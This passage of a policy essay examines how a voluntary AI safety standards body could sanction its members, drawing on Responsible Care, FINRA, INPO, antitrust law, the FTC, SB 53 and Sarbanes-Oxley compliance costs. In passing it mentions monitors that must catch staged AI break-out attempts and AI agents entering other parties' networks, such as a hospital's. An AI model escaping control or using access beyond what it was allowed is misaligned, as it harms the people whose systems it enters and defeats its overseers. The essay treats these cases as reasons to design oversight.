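An auditor that a member can't dismiss will report more breaches, but the member has little reason to change if nothing follows from the report. Let *G* be what a member gains by breaking the standard, *p* the chance that an auditor finds the breach and the standards body upholds the finding, and *S* what the sanction costs the member. Breaking the standard doesn't pay if

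*p* × *S* > *G*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member gains $20 million by skipping a required test and releasing its model early. If auditors find half of such breaches and the standards body upholds half of the findings, the probability of a sanction, *p*, is 0.25, and the sanction has to cost the member more than $80 million to outweigh the gain. If *p* were 0.1, it would have to cost more than $200 million.

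Most voluntary standards have no sanction heavier than expulsion, which costs a company no more than its membership is worth. Fines don't raise this limit by themselves, because a member can resign rather than pay a fine larger than the value of its membership. In this example, membership therefore has to be worth more than $80 million to deter the breach. An expelled company in the earlier free-rider example would lose a net $12 million a year, so it would have to stay out for nearly seven years to lose $80 million. If it could rejoin after two years, it would lose only $24 million and the breach would be profitable.

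Membership may be worth less to a company than a standards body hopes. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, points out that companies can get many of an association's benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining.

### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, a programme in the US chemical industry, shows what can happen when a standard has almost no sanctions. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched it in 1989, after accidents such as the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste and releases, for example, but let each company decide by how much. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the association the result,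 signed by their chief executive.

The association could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution.

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database in which US factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care, and the rest were the comparison group. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

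Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known companies. Members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. The gap in yearly improvement was real but modest, at about a ninth of the usual variation between companies. Total emissions show a similar pattern. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. For individual plants, it rose by about 13 points for non-members and about 6 for members.

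The result is weaker when King and Lenox compare each company only with its own record before and after it joined or left. Members still did worse, but the difference could be due to chance. Few companies joined or left during the period, so this test relied on little data. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme slowed its members down, and more confident that it didn't speed them up.

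Several other things could explain part of the gap. Members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier, or may already have made the cheap improvements. The programme may also have pushed non-members to improve by drawing critics' attention to them, so it may have done more good than the comparison suggests. The data cover toxic emissions but not accidents, which several of the codes also addressed. And since the study covers one programme without sanctions, it can't show that sanctions would have made that programme work.

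*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses a different method and reaches a harsher conclusion, estimating that Responsible Care raised its members' pollution intensity by 15.1 percent. The study followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. To separate the programme's effect from existing differences between members and non-members, it used factors that influenced whether a company joined but should not have affected its pollution directly. One possible reason for the increase, which King and Lenox discuss, is that members faced less pressure from outsiders and could point to the programme if something went wrong.

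### Programmes that expel and programmes that certify

Unlike the Responsible Care studies, a 2003 study by Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compares different programmes. It covers four trade association programmes and over 4,000 US companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to the summary in Lenox (2003), *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, companies that polluted more tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that didn't comply, and the less successful ones had none.

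This fits the deterrence condition, since a polluter gains little by joining a programme that is likely to expel it. But there were only four programmes, and they differed in more than their record of expulsions. Lenox presents the link as speculation. The finding is also about which companies join, so it doesn't show that members behave better after joining.

Responsible Care later became stricter. According to Quality Digest, from 2005 it required outside certification at headquarters and individual plants, and the association began to post members' performance data on a public website. Andrew King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, cites a government report that credits his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

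Later studies found little sign of the improvement that certification was meant to bring. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) looked at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit. An earlier version of the accident study, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, also cites research finding that self-regulation improved performance, so the wider record is mixed.

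A likely reason for the weak results is that certifiers checked whether a company had a management system for planning, carrying out and reviewing its safety work, and a company can have such a system and still pollute heavily. Certification raised the chance of catching a member without the right procedures, but it set no limit on emissions. An AI standard would repeat this mistake if its auditors certified that a developer had a safety framework and a risk committee, but no sanction depended on how the developer's models or monitors performed.

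### FINRA and INPO

Two American self-regulators can impose much stronger sanctions, and both depend on the state to do so. In 2021 FINRA, which regulates brokers, ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million. Robinhood could not avoid the payment by resigning, because it needs FINRA membership to deal with the public. For a broker, *S* can therefore be as large as the value of its whole business.

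FINRA must follow formal procedures under government supervision when it uses this power. Its enforcement staff bring a case before a hearing panel and must show that a breach more likely than not occurred. The broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and then to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), an appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm in a fast-track case before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the firm might have gone out of business by the time of a later review.

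The other example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US reactor operators founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects and grades plants, and the chief executives of the operating companies learn one another's grades. It cannot fine an operator or close a plant, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close one. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the Commission, which then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Two referrals in about 20 years seem to have been enough to make the threat of referral believable.

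A bad INPO grade also costs an operator money through its insurance premiums, even if INPO imposes no sanction. US rules require operators to insure against the cost of stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, expects its members to belong to INPO and takes their INPO grades into account when setting premiums.

The political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point out that INPO had other advantages over Responsible Care, including fewer companies and less competition between them. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and no agency can respond to a private inspector's bad grade by ordering a company to stop training a model.

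Stan reports that the Standards Authority's enforcement powers remain unsettled. Under Demis Hassabis's earlier proposal, as described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them would become a legal condition for selling a frontier model in the United States. Only that later stage would give the body enforcement power like FINRA's. Until then, its main attraction would be the status of having a model that counts as "frontier", which Hassabis expects companies to want.

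### A ladder of sanctions

A body whose only sanction is expulsion will usually do nothing, because expulsion is too severe for smaller failures such as a late report. It needs lighter sanctions for these failures and a fixed order for escalating them. The sequence below, including its time limits, is illustrative.

| Sanction | Who decides | Standard of proof | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction plan | Compliance staff of the standards body | A documented finding by the auditor | To the head of compliance, within 10 working days |
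| Public notice | A panel of three people with no ties to any member | More likely than not | To a second panel, which rules before publication |
| Suspension of the compliance mark | The same panel | More likely than not | To the second panel within 30 days; the suspension starts at once only if the danger is immediate |
| Contractual payment | An outside arbitrator | More likely than not, for the breach and for the loss | To a court, on narrow grounds such as bias |
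| Expulsion | Directors with no ties to any member, by a two-thirds vote | Clear and convincing evidence | To an outside arbitrator |
| Referral to a regulator | The head of compliance | Reasonable suspicion of unlawful conduct or serious danger | None, but the member's reply goes with the file |

Under the earlier illustrative rule, a member's monitor must catch at least 190 of 200 staged break-out attempts. If it catches only 183 one quarter, the auditor reports the result, and the compliance staff give the member 60 days to find the fault, repair it and repeat the test. An honest member with an ordinary technical problem should face nothing more severe than this. The repair plan needs a deadline and a measurable result, because a member could otherwise keep correcting the same fault for years.

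If the monitor fails again, the panel publishes a notice that names the member and the rule and gives the two scores. This costs the standards body almost nothing and lets customers judge the result. But a false notice can do damage that a retraction can't repair, so the member can appeal before publication.

After a third failure, or if the member ignores the plan, the panel suspends the compliance mark. The member may no longer tell customers that it meets the standard, but all its duties still apply and the auditor keeps its access. Suspension is probably the most useful of the sanctions, because it removes much of the value of membership without ending the inspections.

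A contractual payment can deter members that care little about the mark. Each member agrees to the payment when it joins, and can place a deposit with a third party so that it can't avoid paying by resigning. If membership is worth $50 million to a company and it has another $40 million on deposit, the most it can lose is $90 million, which would be enough in the opening example. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term meant to punish, and allow only a reasonable estimate of the loss a breach causes. The body could charge for extra audits and retests, and perhaps for damage to the mark's reputation, but it may not be able to justify $40 million.

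Expulsion requires stronger evidence than the other sanctions because wrongly expelling a member could badly harm a competitor of the remaining members. "Clear and convincing" is an American legal standard between "more likely than not" and the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt". But stricter proof weakens deterrence. If it cuts the share of findings that the body upholds from half to a quarter, *p* in the opening example falls to 0.125 and the sanction must exceed $160 million. Much of the deterrence will therefore have to come from the lighter sanctions, which the body can impose more often.

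Referral to the authorities is the last sanction in the table, but it shouldn't have to wait for the others. If an auditor finds that a member's agents are inside someone else's computer system, the head of compliance should be able to call the authorities that day. A low standard of proof is acceptable for a referral because the regulator makes its own inquiry before it punishes anyone. Members should not vote on referrals, because each would be thinking about how its own next incident would be handled.

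### When expulsion ends oversight

A broker expelled by FINRA has to stop dealing with the public, but an AI developer expelled by a voluntary standards body can carry on training and selling models. The developer also no longer has to admit the auditor, publish its results or report incidents to the body, even though outsiders most need to watch the companies that the body has most reason to expel.

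A member can also bring this about by resigning, as Lenox notes. A membership contract could require a departing company to let the auditor finish its work, as in the model clause on auditors, and to keep its logs and report serious incidents for two years after leaving. If the company refused, a court could award damages, but damages wouldn't give the auditor access to the logs. It is therefore better to suspend the mark for a long time before considering expulsion, and to refer the case to a regulator before the member leaves.

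Large members are even harder to expel. Responsible Care depended on a few large companies such as Dow and DuPont, and Lenox thinks the programme would probably have collapsed without them. The Standards Authority could hardly expel any of its three founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, without losing a large share of its income and much of its claim to speak for the industry. The founders would know this, so the threat of expulsion would mostly deter smaller members.

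Expelling a member can still be right if its presence has made the label misleading, but it doesn't make the remaining members comply. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, which certifies plantations and mills, removed members in 2015. Only 57 of its 119 registered growers had any certified mills, according to figures from the conservation group WWF reported in Smith (2015).

### Antitrust limits

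The members of an AI standards body would be competitors, and US antitrust law restricts joint action by competitors against one of them. King and Lenox note that these rules often limit an association's use of explicit penalties. Lenox adds that fines may also worry antitrust enforcers, and that companies may not jointly boycott a rival or raise its prices.

Expulsion is not automatically illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), which concerned a purchasing cooperative that had expelled a shop without a hearing, the Supreme Court held that courts should normally weigh such an expulsion's effects on competition. They may rule it illegal without weighing those effects if the group has market power or exclusive control of something companies need to compete.

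For an AI standard, this means that making *S* large enough to work also increases the legal risk of using it. If customers barely notice the compliance mark, losing it doesn't harm a company's ability to compete, but it doesn't deter anyone either. If governments, banks and insurers all insist on the mark, the threat of losing it is strong, but an expelled company has a better argument that its rivals have shut it out of the market.

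A standards body can break antitrust law even if it means to protect the public. An engineers' association banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) because the law doesn't allow an industry to decide that competition itself is bad for the public. An AI standards body would face the same problem if it argued that rivals should release models more slowly because racing is dangerous. It would face less legal risk if it expelled a company for failing a published safety test that applied to every member.

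The body should also let each member decide how to treat an expelled company. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a heater manufacturer complained that a gas association had refused its heaters a seal of approval and that utilities in the association wouldn't supply gas for them. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. A parallel would arise in AI if members that sell chips or cloud computing agreed to cut off a developer that had lost its mark.

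These cases support a procedure like the one in the ladder, with published criteria, decision-makers from outside the industry, a hearing, written reasons, an appeal and a way back in. Enforcers have also become more open to self-regulation, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Lenox raises the possibility of the state letting companies punish rivals that refuse to comply, but warns that it would have to weigh the benefit against the danger that companies would use this permission to fix prices or keep newcomers out.

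### The FTC and public promises

Sanctions from outside the standards body avoid several of these problems, because a company can't escape them by resigning its membership. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices in most industries. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The Cato Institute suggests that the White House Accord could become enforceable in this way, since companies made their commitments in public. The National Law Review, by contrast, says there is no legal consequence for failing to comply. The Accord itself creates no legal duty, but a company that falsely tells customers it is keeping the Accord may be breaking consumer law.

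The FTC would find it hard to win a case on the Accord's present wording. It would have to show that a company's controls were not "robust", which is largely a matter of opinion. A promise about the future is also hard to prove false, because a company can say that it meant the promise at the time and later changed its mind.

A standard can make the FTC's job much easier by requiring a specific statement about what a member has already done. Every year, a senior executive could sign and publish a sentence such as "Between January and December we ran every test on the list before each release and reported every result." Under the earlier illustrative rule, the auditor would have access to the test logs. If the logs contradict the statement, it was false when the executive signed it.

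For a first deception, the FTC typically gets an order that forbids the company from repeating it, then seeks fines if the company violates the order. In 2012 Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. A fine can be large enough to satisfy the deterrence condition even for a very large company, but this one came seven years after the order, which is slow given how fast AI changes. A company can also avoid these sanctions by making no specific promises, since the FTC would then have nothing to enforce. A standards body therefore has to insist on the annual statement.

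Cato also worries about giving the government too much discretion. The Accord doesn't specify whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, or whether sanctions would be only financial. The executive might instead use tools such as export controls to keep a company's models off the market. Companies may fear such an uncertain threat without knowing how to avoid it.

### Fines under SB 53

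The fines in California's SB 53 apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's attorney general can sue one that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or doesn't follow its own safety framework.

The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with the gains at stake. With a *p* of 0.25, a single maximum fine deters only breaches worth less than $250,000. Fines would reach the $80 million of the opening example only after 80 violations, each fined the maximum. A lawsuit also brings bad publicity and forces a company to hand over documents, which may deter it more than the fine does.

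The law could still support a voluntary standard. It requires large developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. A standards body could require every member to state in its framework that it will follow the standard. A company that broke the standard would then also be breaking its own framework, and the attorney general could sue even if the company had left the standards body. The company could remove this commitment from its framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

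Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that several bipartisan bills in Congress would strengthen federal powers by requiring audits, incident reports and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law.

### Customers and insurers

Business customers can make losing the compliance mark costly for a developer without waiting for a regulator. Tam advises them to review their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting duties, and to have a way of switching off autonomous functions. A bank could also require its supplier to keep the mark, to tell it within two days of a suspension, and to let it stop paying or leave if the suspension lasts more than 60 days. If customers with such clauses bring a developer $500 million a year and a fifth of that revenue leaves with them, losing the mark costs the developer $100 million a year. In the opening example,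 that loss would be a sufficient sanction without a fine.

Each customer should decide on its own, to avoid antitrust trouble and because customers sometimes want more than the standard requires. In the palm oil trade, buyers, traders and growers adopted their own zero-deforestation policies. These policies added environmental protections to the Roundtable's standards and by 2015 had overshadowed the Roundtable, according to the founder of the news site Mongabay, whom Smith quotes. However, a customer that depends on one developer's model may not be able to leave. Customers also care most about failures that affect them, and less about a dangerous experiment on a model that the developer never sells.

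An insurer can charge more after a suspension, and in many cases it can cancel a policy if the customer lied to get it. A developer that gives its insurer a false certificate therefore risks having no cover when it needs to make a claim. INPO's insurer has influence because reactor operators must have insurance, but no general rule requires AI developers to insure against harm from their models, so a developer that dislikes the terms can often go uninsured.

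### Concealment and self-reporting

Larger sanctions don't always deter more, because they also make hiding a breach more worthwhile. Suppose a member can cut *p*, the probability of being sanctioned, from 0.25 to 0.1 by spending $8 million on concealment, such as keeping discussions out of writing or narrowing what its monitors record. With a gain of $20 million and a sanction of $100 million, an open breach would cost $25 million on average and wouldn't pay. A concealed breach would pay, because it would cost $18 million: $10 million in expected sanctions plus the $8 million for concealment. To deter the breach, the sanction would now have to exceed $120 million instead of $80 million. Concealment also deprives outsiders of evidence that would have helped them prevent the next accident.

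The usual way to encourage members to report their own breaches is to punish them less when they do. A member that reports itself should lose at least what it gained, but less than it would expect to lose by staying silent. For example, if a deliberate breach gains a member $20 million and the sanction is raised to $150 million, a member that hides the breach can expect to lose $23 million. The penalty for a deliberate breach that a member reports itself therefore has to be between $20 million and $23 million. If it were lower, a member could break the rule on purpose, report itself and keep part of the gain.

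Accidental breaches usually bring no such gain, so the standards body can waive the sanction and ask only that the member fix the problem. The US aviation regulator has done something similar for decades. Pilots and others can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the regulator normally waives the penalty if they do so within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

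Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that Australia's parliamentary committee on AI has proposed extending "limited-use" protections to the information that companies must give certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity. Under the proposal, which is not yet law, regulators could not use that information to impose penalties, but they could still investigate independently and punish the company for what they found.

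This is a sensible compromise because it protects the report without excusing the conduct. A company has less reason to leave out embarrassing details, but it can't escape punishment just by disclosing them first. However, it will be hard to separate evidence that came from the report from evidence found independently. Once one agency knows that an AI agent entered a hospital's network in June, another agency that hears of it knows where to look, and its "independent" investigation may rely heavily on the protected report. Companies will trust the rule only if regulators can show where their evidence came from.

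A private standards body can't promise this much. It can waive its own sanctions, but a court may order it to hand over its files, and a regulator doesn't have to be as lenient. Members should know this before they report. The body can still offer a reduced sanction to a member that reports a breach within five days of noticing it and before the auditor finds it, supplies the logs, and repairs the fault. A member whose staff knew and said nothing would face the full sanction. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to establish when the staff first knew, so destroying alert logs or internal messages should carry a heavier sanction than most of the breaches they might reveal.

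## What compliance costs and whether small developers can join

A standards body can sanction only the companies that have joined, and a small developer may decide that it can't afford to join. The membership fee is often the smallest cost. A member must also pay for staff to run its controls and keep records, computing power and experts to test its models, an auditor, and probably better security. It may lose sales too, because it has to finish testing a model before releasing it.

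### Fixed costs and costs per model

A company pays some of these costs once, however many models it makes, and others again for each model. If its fixed costs are *F*, it makes *m* models a year at a compliance cost of *v* each, and its revenue is *R*, then compliance takes up

(*F* + *mv*) / *R*

of its revenue. A fixed cost of $2 million is 20 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 million a year, before it has tested a single model. For a company that earns $50 billion, it is 0.004 percent.

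| Cost | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| Membership fee | Fixed, unless the standards body scales it to revenue |
| Staff | Mostly fixed, since even one model needs a safety framework, logs and somebody to answer the auditor |
| Evaluation computing | The number of models, tests and runs |
| Expert labour | Writing a test is a one-off cost, but open-ended searches for dangers recur with each model |
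| Audit | Fixed for the company's governance, per model for test and training records |
| Security upgrades | Mostly fixed, though more sites and staff add to them |
| Delayed release | The sales that the new model would have brought in |

Delay is probably the largest cost for a big developer. If a new model would add $200 million a week in sales (an invented figure), a four-week wait costs $800 million, or 1.6 percent of revenue for the $50 billion company. If the small company's model would add $100,000 a week, the same wait costs $400,000, or 4 percent of its revenue. The large company should be willing to hire more testers if that shortens the wait, while the small one might rather wait than pay for them, unless it is about to run out of cash.

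Measuring compliance costs against revenue can exaggerate the burden. A start-up that spends $500 million on training before its first sale has no revenue, but it can afford $2 million for compliance. Companies with little revenue and little funding are the ones that struggle to pay.

### Current prices

The Frontier Model Forum lists no fee on its *Membership* page, but it asks members to help fund its safety work for at least three years. According to its *Our mission* page, member fees fund the organisation and members' representatives sit on its operating board. The other membership conditions probably exclude more small companies than the fee does. An applicant must prove it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, and that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a deployment.

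Two other AI associations publish their prices, though neither enforces a safety standard. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, has a free community whose members contribute staff time or other resources to at least one project. Its paid industry association has an invitation-only top tier that costs $75,000 a year and includes a seat on a steering committee. New Zealand's AI Forum scales its fee to revenue, charging $11,500 a year for companies with revenue of $50 million to $75 million and $17,500 for those above that. The higher fee is about 0.02 percent of revenue for a company just above $75 million, but a company with revenue of $50 billion would pay the same amount.

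Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems, has no fixed price. Certifiers usually charge by the audit day, and the number of days depends largely on how many people work on the systems. To use invented figures, a 12-day audit at $2,500 a day would cost $30,000, plus the company's own preparation and yearly follow-up visits. Many small developers could afford that. But the certificate covers a company's management system, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care program showed that such a system can be weak evidence of results.

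The cost of evaluations varies widely. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that compares AI agents, reported in 2025 that it had spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 each. ARC Prize's two tests of GPT-6 Astra on a single benchmark in September 2026 cost about $19,000 and $26,000. Both groups publish leaderboards and sell no compliance services, so they have little reason to exaggerate these costs.

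The tolerance band for reproducing results requires about 200 runs from each side. At $2 a run, a member pays $400 per test. For a long agent task at $100 a run, it pays $20,000 per test, or $200,000 per model for ten such tests.

These prices may rise quickly. Gundlach and co-authors found in 2025 that the cost of running benchmarks on frontier models had multiplied by 3 to 18 each year. At that rate, a $20,000 test would cost between $60,000 and $360,000 a year later. The cost rises because the models tested are more capable and do more work per question. It should therefore rise less for a small developer whose models stay well behind the frontier.

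### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost small companies

AI safety standards are too new for good measurements of what they cost small members. The closest precedent is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 404(a) requires managers of public companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment. An AI standard that combined an annual statement by the member with an audit would work in much the same way, except that members would join voluntarily.

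The early burden of reporting on controls fell heavily on small companies. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* shows that among companies that filed these reports in 2004, median audit fees were 1.14 percent of revenue for those worth less than $75 million and 0.13 percent for those worth over $1 billion. Among companies that didn't file, the medians were 0.79 percent for small companies and 0.07 percent for large ones. Filing was associated with an extra 0.35 percentage points for small companies and 0.06 for large ones, although filers may have differed from non-filers in other ways.

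More recent figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) looked at 98 companies between 2019 and 2023. Audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption from the outside attestation. They had risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, when some companies paid their auditors for a rehearsal, and rose by another $47,000 the year after. GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent all public companies.

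Ho reports in *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens* that Representative Ann Wagner, who chairs the House subcommittee on capital markets, put the cost of 404(b) at over $1 million a year for some small companies. Her figure is higher than GAO's median but compatible with it, because some companies pay far more than the median and audit fees are only part of the cost. One biotechnology company, which has an interest in keeping its exemption, told GAO that losing it would add $500,000 to its audit fees and $400,000 to its internal costs.

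GAO's analysis of an older survey suggests that auditors' fees made up almost half of section 404 costs at companies that needed the attestation. A developer budgeting for an AI audit can therefore expect to spend about the same amount on its own staff and systems as on the auditor.

In a 2023 survey by Protiviti, a consulting firm that sells help with Sarbanes-Oxley, internal compliance costs grew slowly with company revenue. Companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent $1 million to $1.3 million on average, and those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. The number of locations mattered more, with companies spending about $700,000 if they had one and about $1.6 million if they had ten or more. The number of models may similarly affect AI developers' costs, since each model adds records and tests.

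Costs can fall if the rules become simpler. In 2007 regulators told companies and auditors to focus on the risks most likely to cause serious errors in the accounts. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) found that audit costs had declined for companies of all sizes since 2004. But costs can also rise when the text of the rules stays the same. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that its auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that the fee rose from $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed stricter demands from the board that inspects auditors. The board's officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently.

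### What the exemptions did to financial reporting

In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from the outside attestation. Two years later it exempted young "emerging growth" companies for up to five years; the revenue limit for these companies is now $1.235 billion. Managers at both kinds of company still have to assess their company's controls.

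The usual measure of reporting quality is how often companies issue restatements, meaning corrections to accounts they have already published. The evidence that exempt companies do worse is weaker than defenders of the audit might hope. From 2005 to 2011, exempt companies made up 60 percent of all companies and almost 64 percent of those that restated. Later figures from the SEC, for serious restatements only, are more mixed:

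| Companies | Outside attestation | Average share restating each year, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Exempt | 2.5% |
| Emerging growth | Exempt | 4.0% |
| Medium-sized | Required | 2.7% |
| Large | Required | 1.5% |

Small exempt companies did about as well as medium-sized ones that had the attestation. Emerging growth companies did worst, perhaps because they were young and growing fast rather than because they lacked an attestation. The exemption covered the companies most likely to make serious mistakes, and an AI standard that excused all new developers could do the same.

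Restatements are also an imperfect measure, because a company can correct an error only after someone finds it. SEC officials told GAO that errors may be found at different rates in exempt and non-exempt companies. If weak controls leave errors undetected, restatement counts make exempt companies' reporting look more accurate than it is.

A 2009 study by Audit Analytics, described by GAO, bears more directly on whether outsiders can believe a company's own statement. Among companies that claimed to have effective controls, those without an outside attestation restated their financial statements at a rate 46 percent higher than those with one. The same claim was less reliable when no auditor had checked it, though company size may explain some of the gap.

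Exempt companies could also choose to get the attestation. On average, 7.5 percent of those that got it restated their accounts each year, compared with 8.9 percent of those that didn't. Careful companies are more likely to volunteer, so this doesn't show that the attestation caused the difference, and by 2011 the difference had disappeared. The number of volunteers peaked at 435 out of 6,285 in 2009, when the SEC still planned to make the attestation compulsory for them, and fell to 299 by 2011, after Congress had made the exemption permanent. If an AI standard makes its audit optional for small members, most of them will probably decline.

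Auditors also don't catch everything. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that had to restate their financial statements, in which auditors had warned of weak controls in advance in only 34 percent of cases.

The exemptions freed up money, which some companies said they spent on research. But several of the studies GAO reviewed found that investors were more uncertain about emerging growth companies and paid less for their shares when they first went public, so skipping an audit can also cost a small company money.

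In 2011, the SEC's staff considered extending the exemption from the attestation rule to companies with $75 million to $250 million of publicly held shares. They found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection, according to CAQ (2011), the auditors' trade body, which had an interest in publicising that conclusion. The Journal of Accountancy reports that they also found no conclusive evidence linking the rule to how many companies went public.

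In 2013 GAO urged the SEC to consider making companies state whether they had an outside attestation, and since 2020 a checkbox on the cover of the annual report has shown it. This reform is worth copying, and an AI compliance mark could show which duties the standards body has waived for a small member.

### Does a standard keep newcomers out?

*What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026), an opinion column on the conservative site Townhall, argues against safety rules on the grounds that small developers can't afford the fixed costs. OpenAI can fill a building with lawyers and Anthropic can fund auditors, it says, but "three guys in a garage cannot". The column claims that the leading companies want rules because the rules will crush their smaller competitors.

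FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has voiced a similar suspicion. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September 2026, as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving a personal opinion. He was talking about companies that lobby for binding regulation and seek permission to coordinate with rivals. A voluntary standard doesn't have to involve either, so his remark applies to it only in part.

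Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller competitor, objected to rules "written by a small group of commercially aligned companies", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Cohere later signed the Paris Call, which suggests that Gomez objects more to who writes the rules than to having rules.

The problem, like the antitrust limits on expulsion, arises only once customers insist on the mark. A successful standards body will therefore face this objection eventually, and pointing out that membership is voluntary won't answer it.

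Small developers often pose less risk of harms that grow with use, so they may need fewer checks for those harms. A faulty agent that runs on 500 computers, for example, will usually do less damage than one that runs on five million. But a developer's size has little bearing on the risk that its model will help someone make biological weapons, because a single user may be enough to cause that harm.

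Another reply is that a shared standard can save a small company money by replacing its customers' separate checks. Suppose a developer has 40 business customers and spends $30,000 a year answering each one's questions about safety and security, for a total of $1.2 million. If half of them accept the mark instead, the developer saves $600,000 a year. It is uncertain whether they would. GAO asked credit rating agencies how they would treat an exempt company that volunteered for the outside attestation. Representatives of two said it would raise their confidence in the company's accounts, but another said it might not affect the rating.

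I find the fixed-cost argument a convincing reason to design a standard carefully, but not to do without one. Any company that can train a frontier model from scratch has spent far more than a small start-up could afford. The argument is stronger for companies that cheaply adapt other developers' models, and for those whose models are far from the frontier.

### Developers of open-weight models

An open-weight developer can't recall a released model, so it can't fully carry out some ordinary duties. The Paris Call's signatories promised to shut down their systems when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Mistral signed, but it could shut down only the copies it runs itself. An open-weight developer also has no logs from other people's computers, so it may never learn of an incident.

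The important checks therefore have to come before release. They should include tests of the model with its safeguards removed and after extra training on dangerous material, because anyone who downloads it can do both. This makes testing more expensive, and developers have to pay for it before the model has earned anything. Many open-weight models never earn much, and a university group that gives its model away would have to pay for compliance out of a research grant.

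Some open-weight developers, such as Meta and Alibaba, do not need a subsidy. A standards body should check a developer's total funding, including money from a parent company, before it offers help.

Open-weight developers also have some advantages. Outsiders can test the released model on their own computers, so later checks cost the developer little. Delay also costs less, because a free model has no sales to lose. The standard could require a developer to give approved evaluators the model 60 days before release, or to run it as a hosted service for those 60 days while testers look for flaws. The 60-day figure is invented for illustration, and hosting a very large model would require help.

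Open-weight developers should have to test for dangerous capabilities even if they have little revenue, because their errors are the hardest to correct. But if a cheap initial test shows that a model is far from dangerous, the developer should have to do almost nothing more.

Small developers also need a say in the rules. 李 reports concerns that the planned Standards Authority could become a new barrier to entry and make it especially hard for open-source developers to help set standards. The AI Alliance's structure carries a similar risk, because a seat on its steering committee comes with a $75,000 membership. A standards body could reserve a free voting seat for open-weight developers.

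### Ways to make membership affordable

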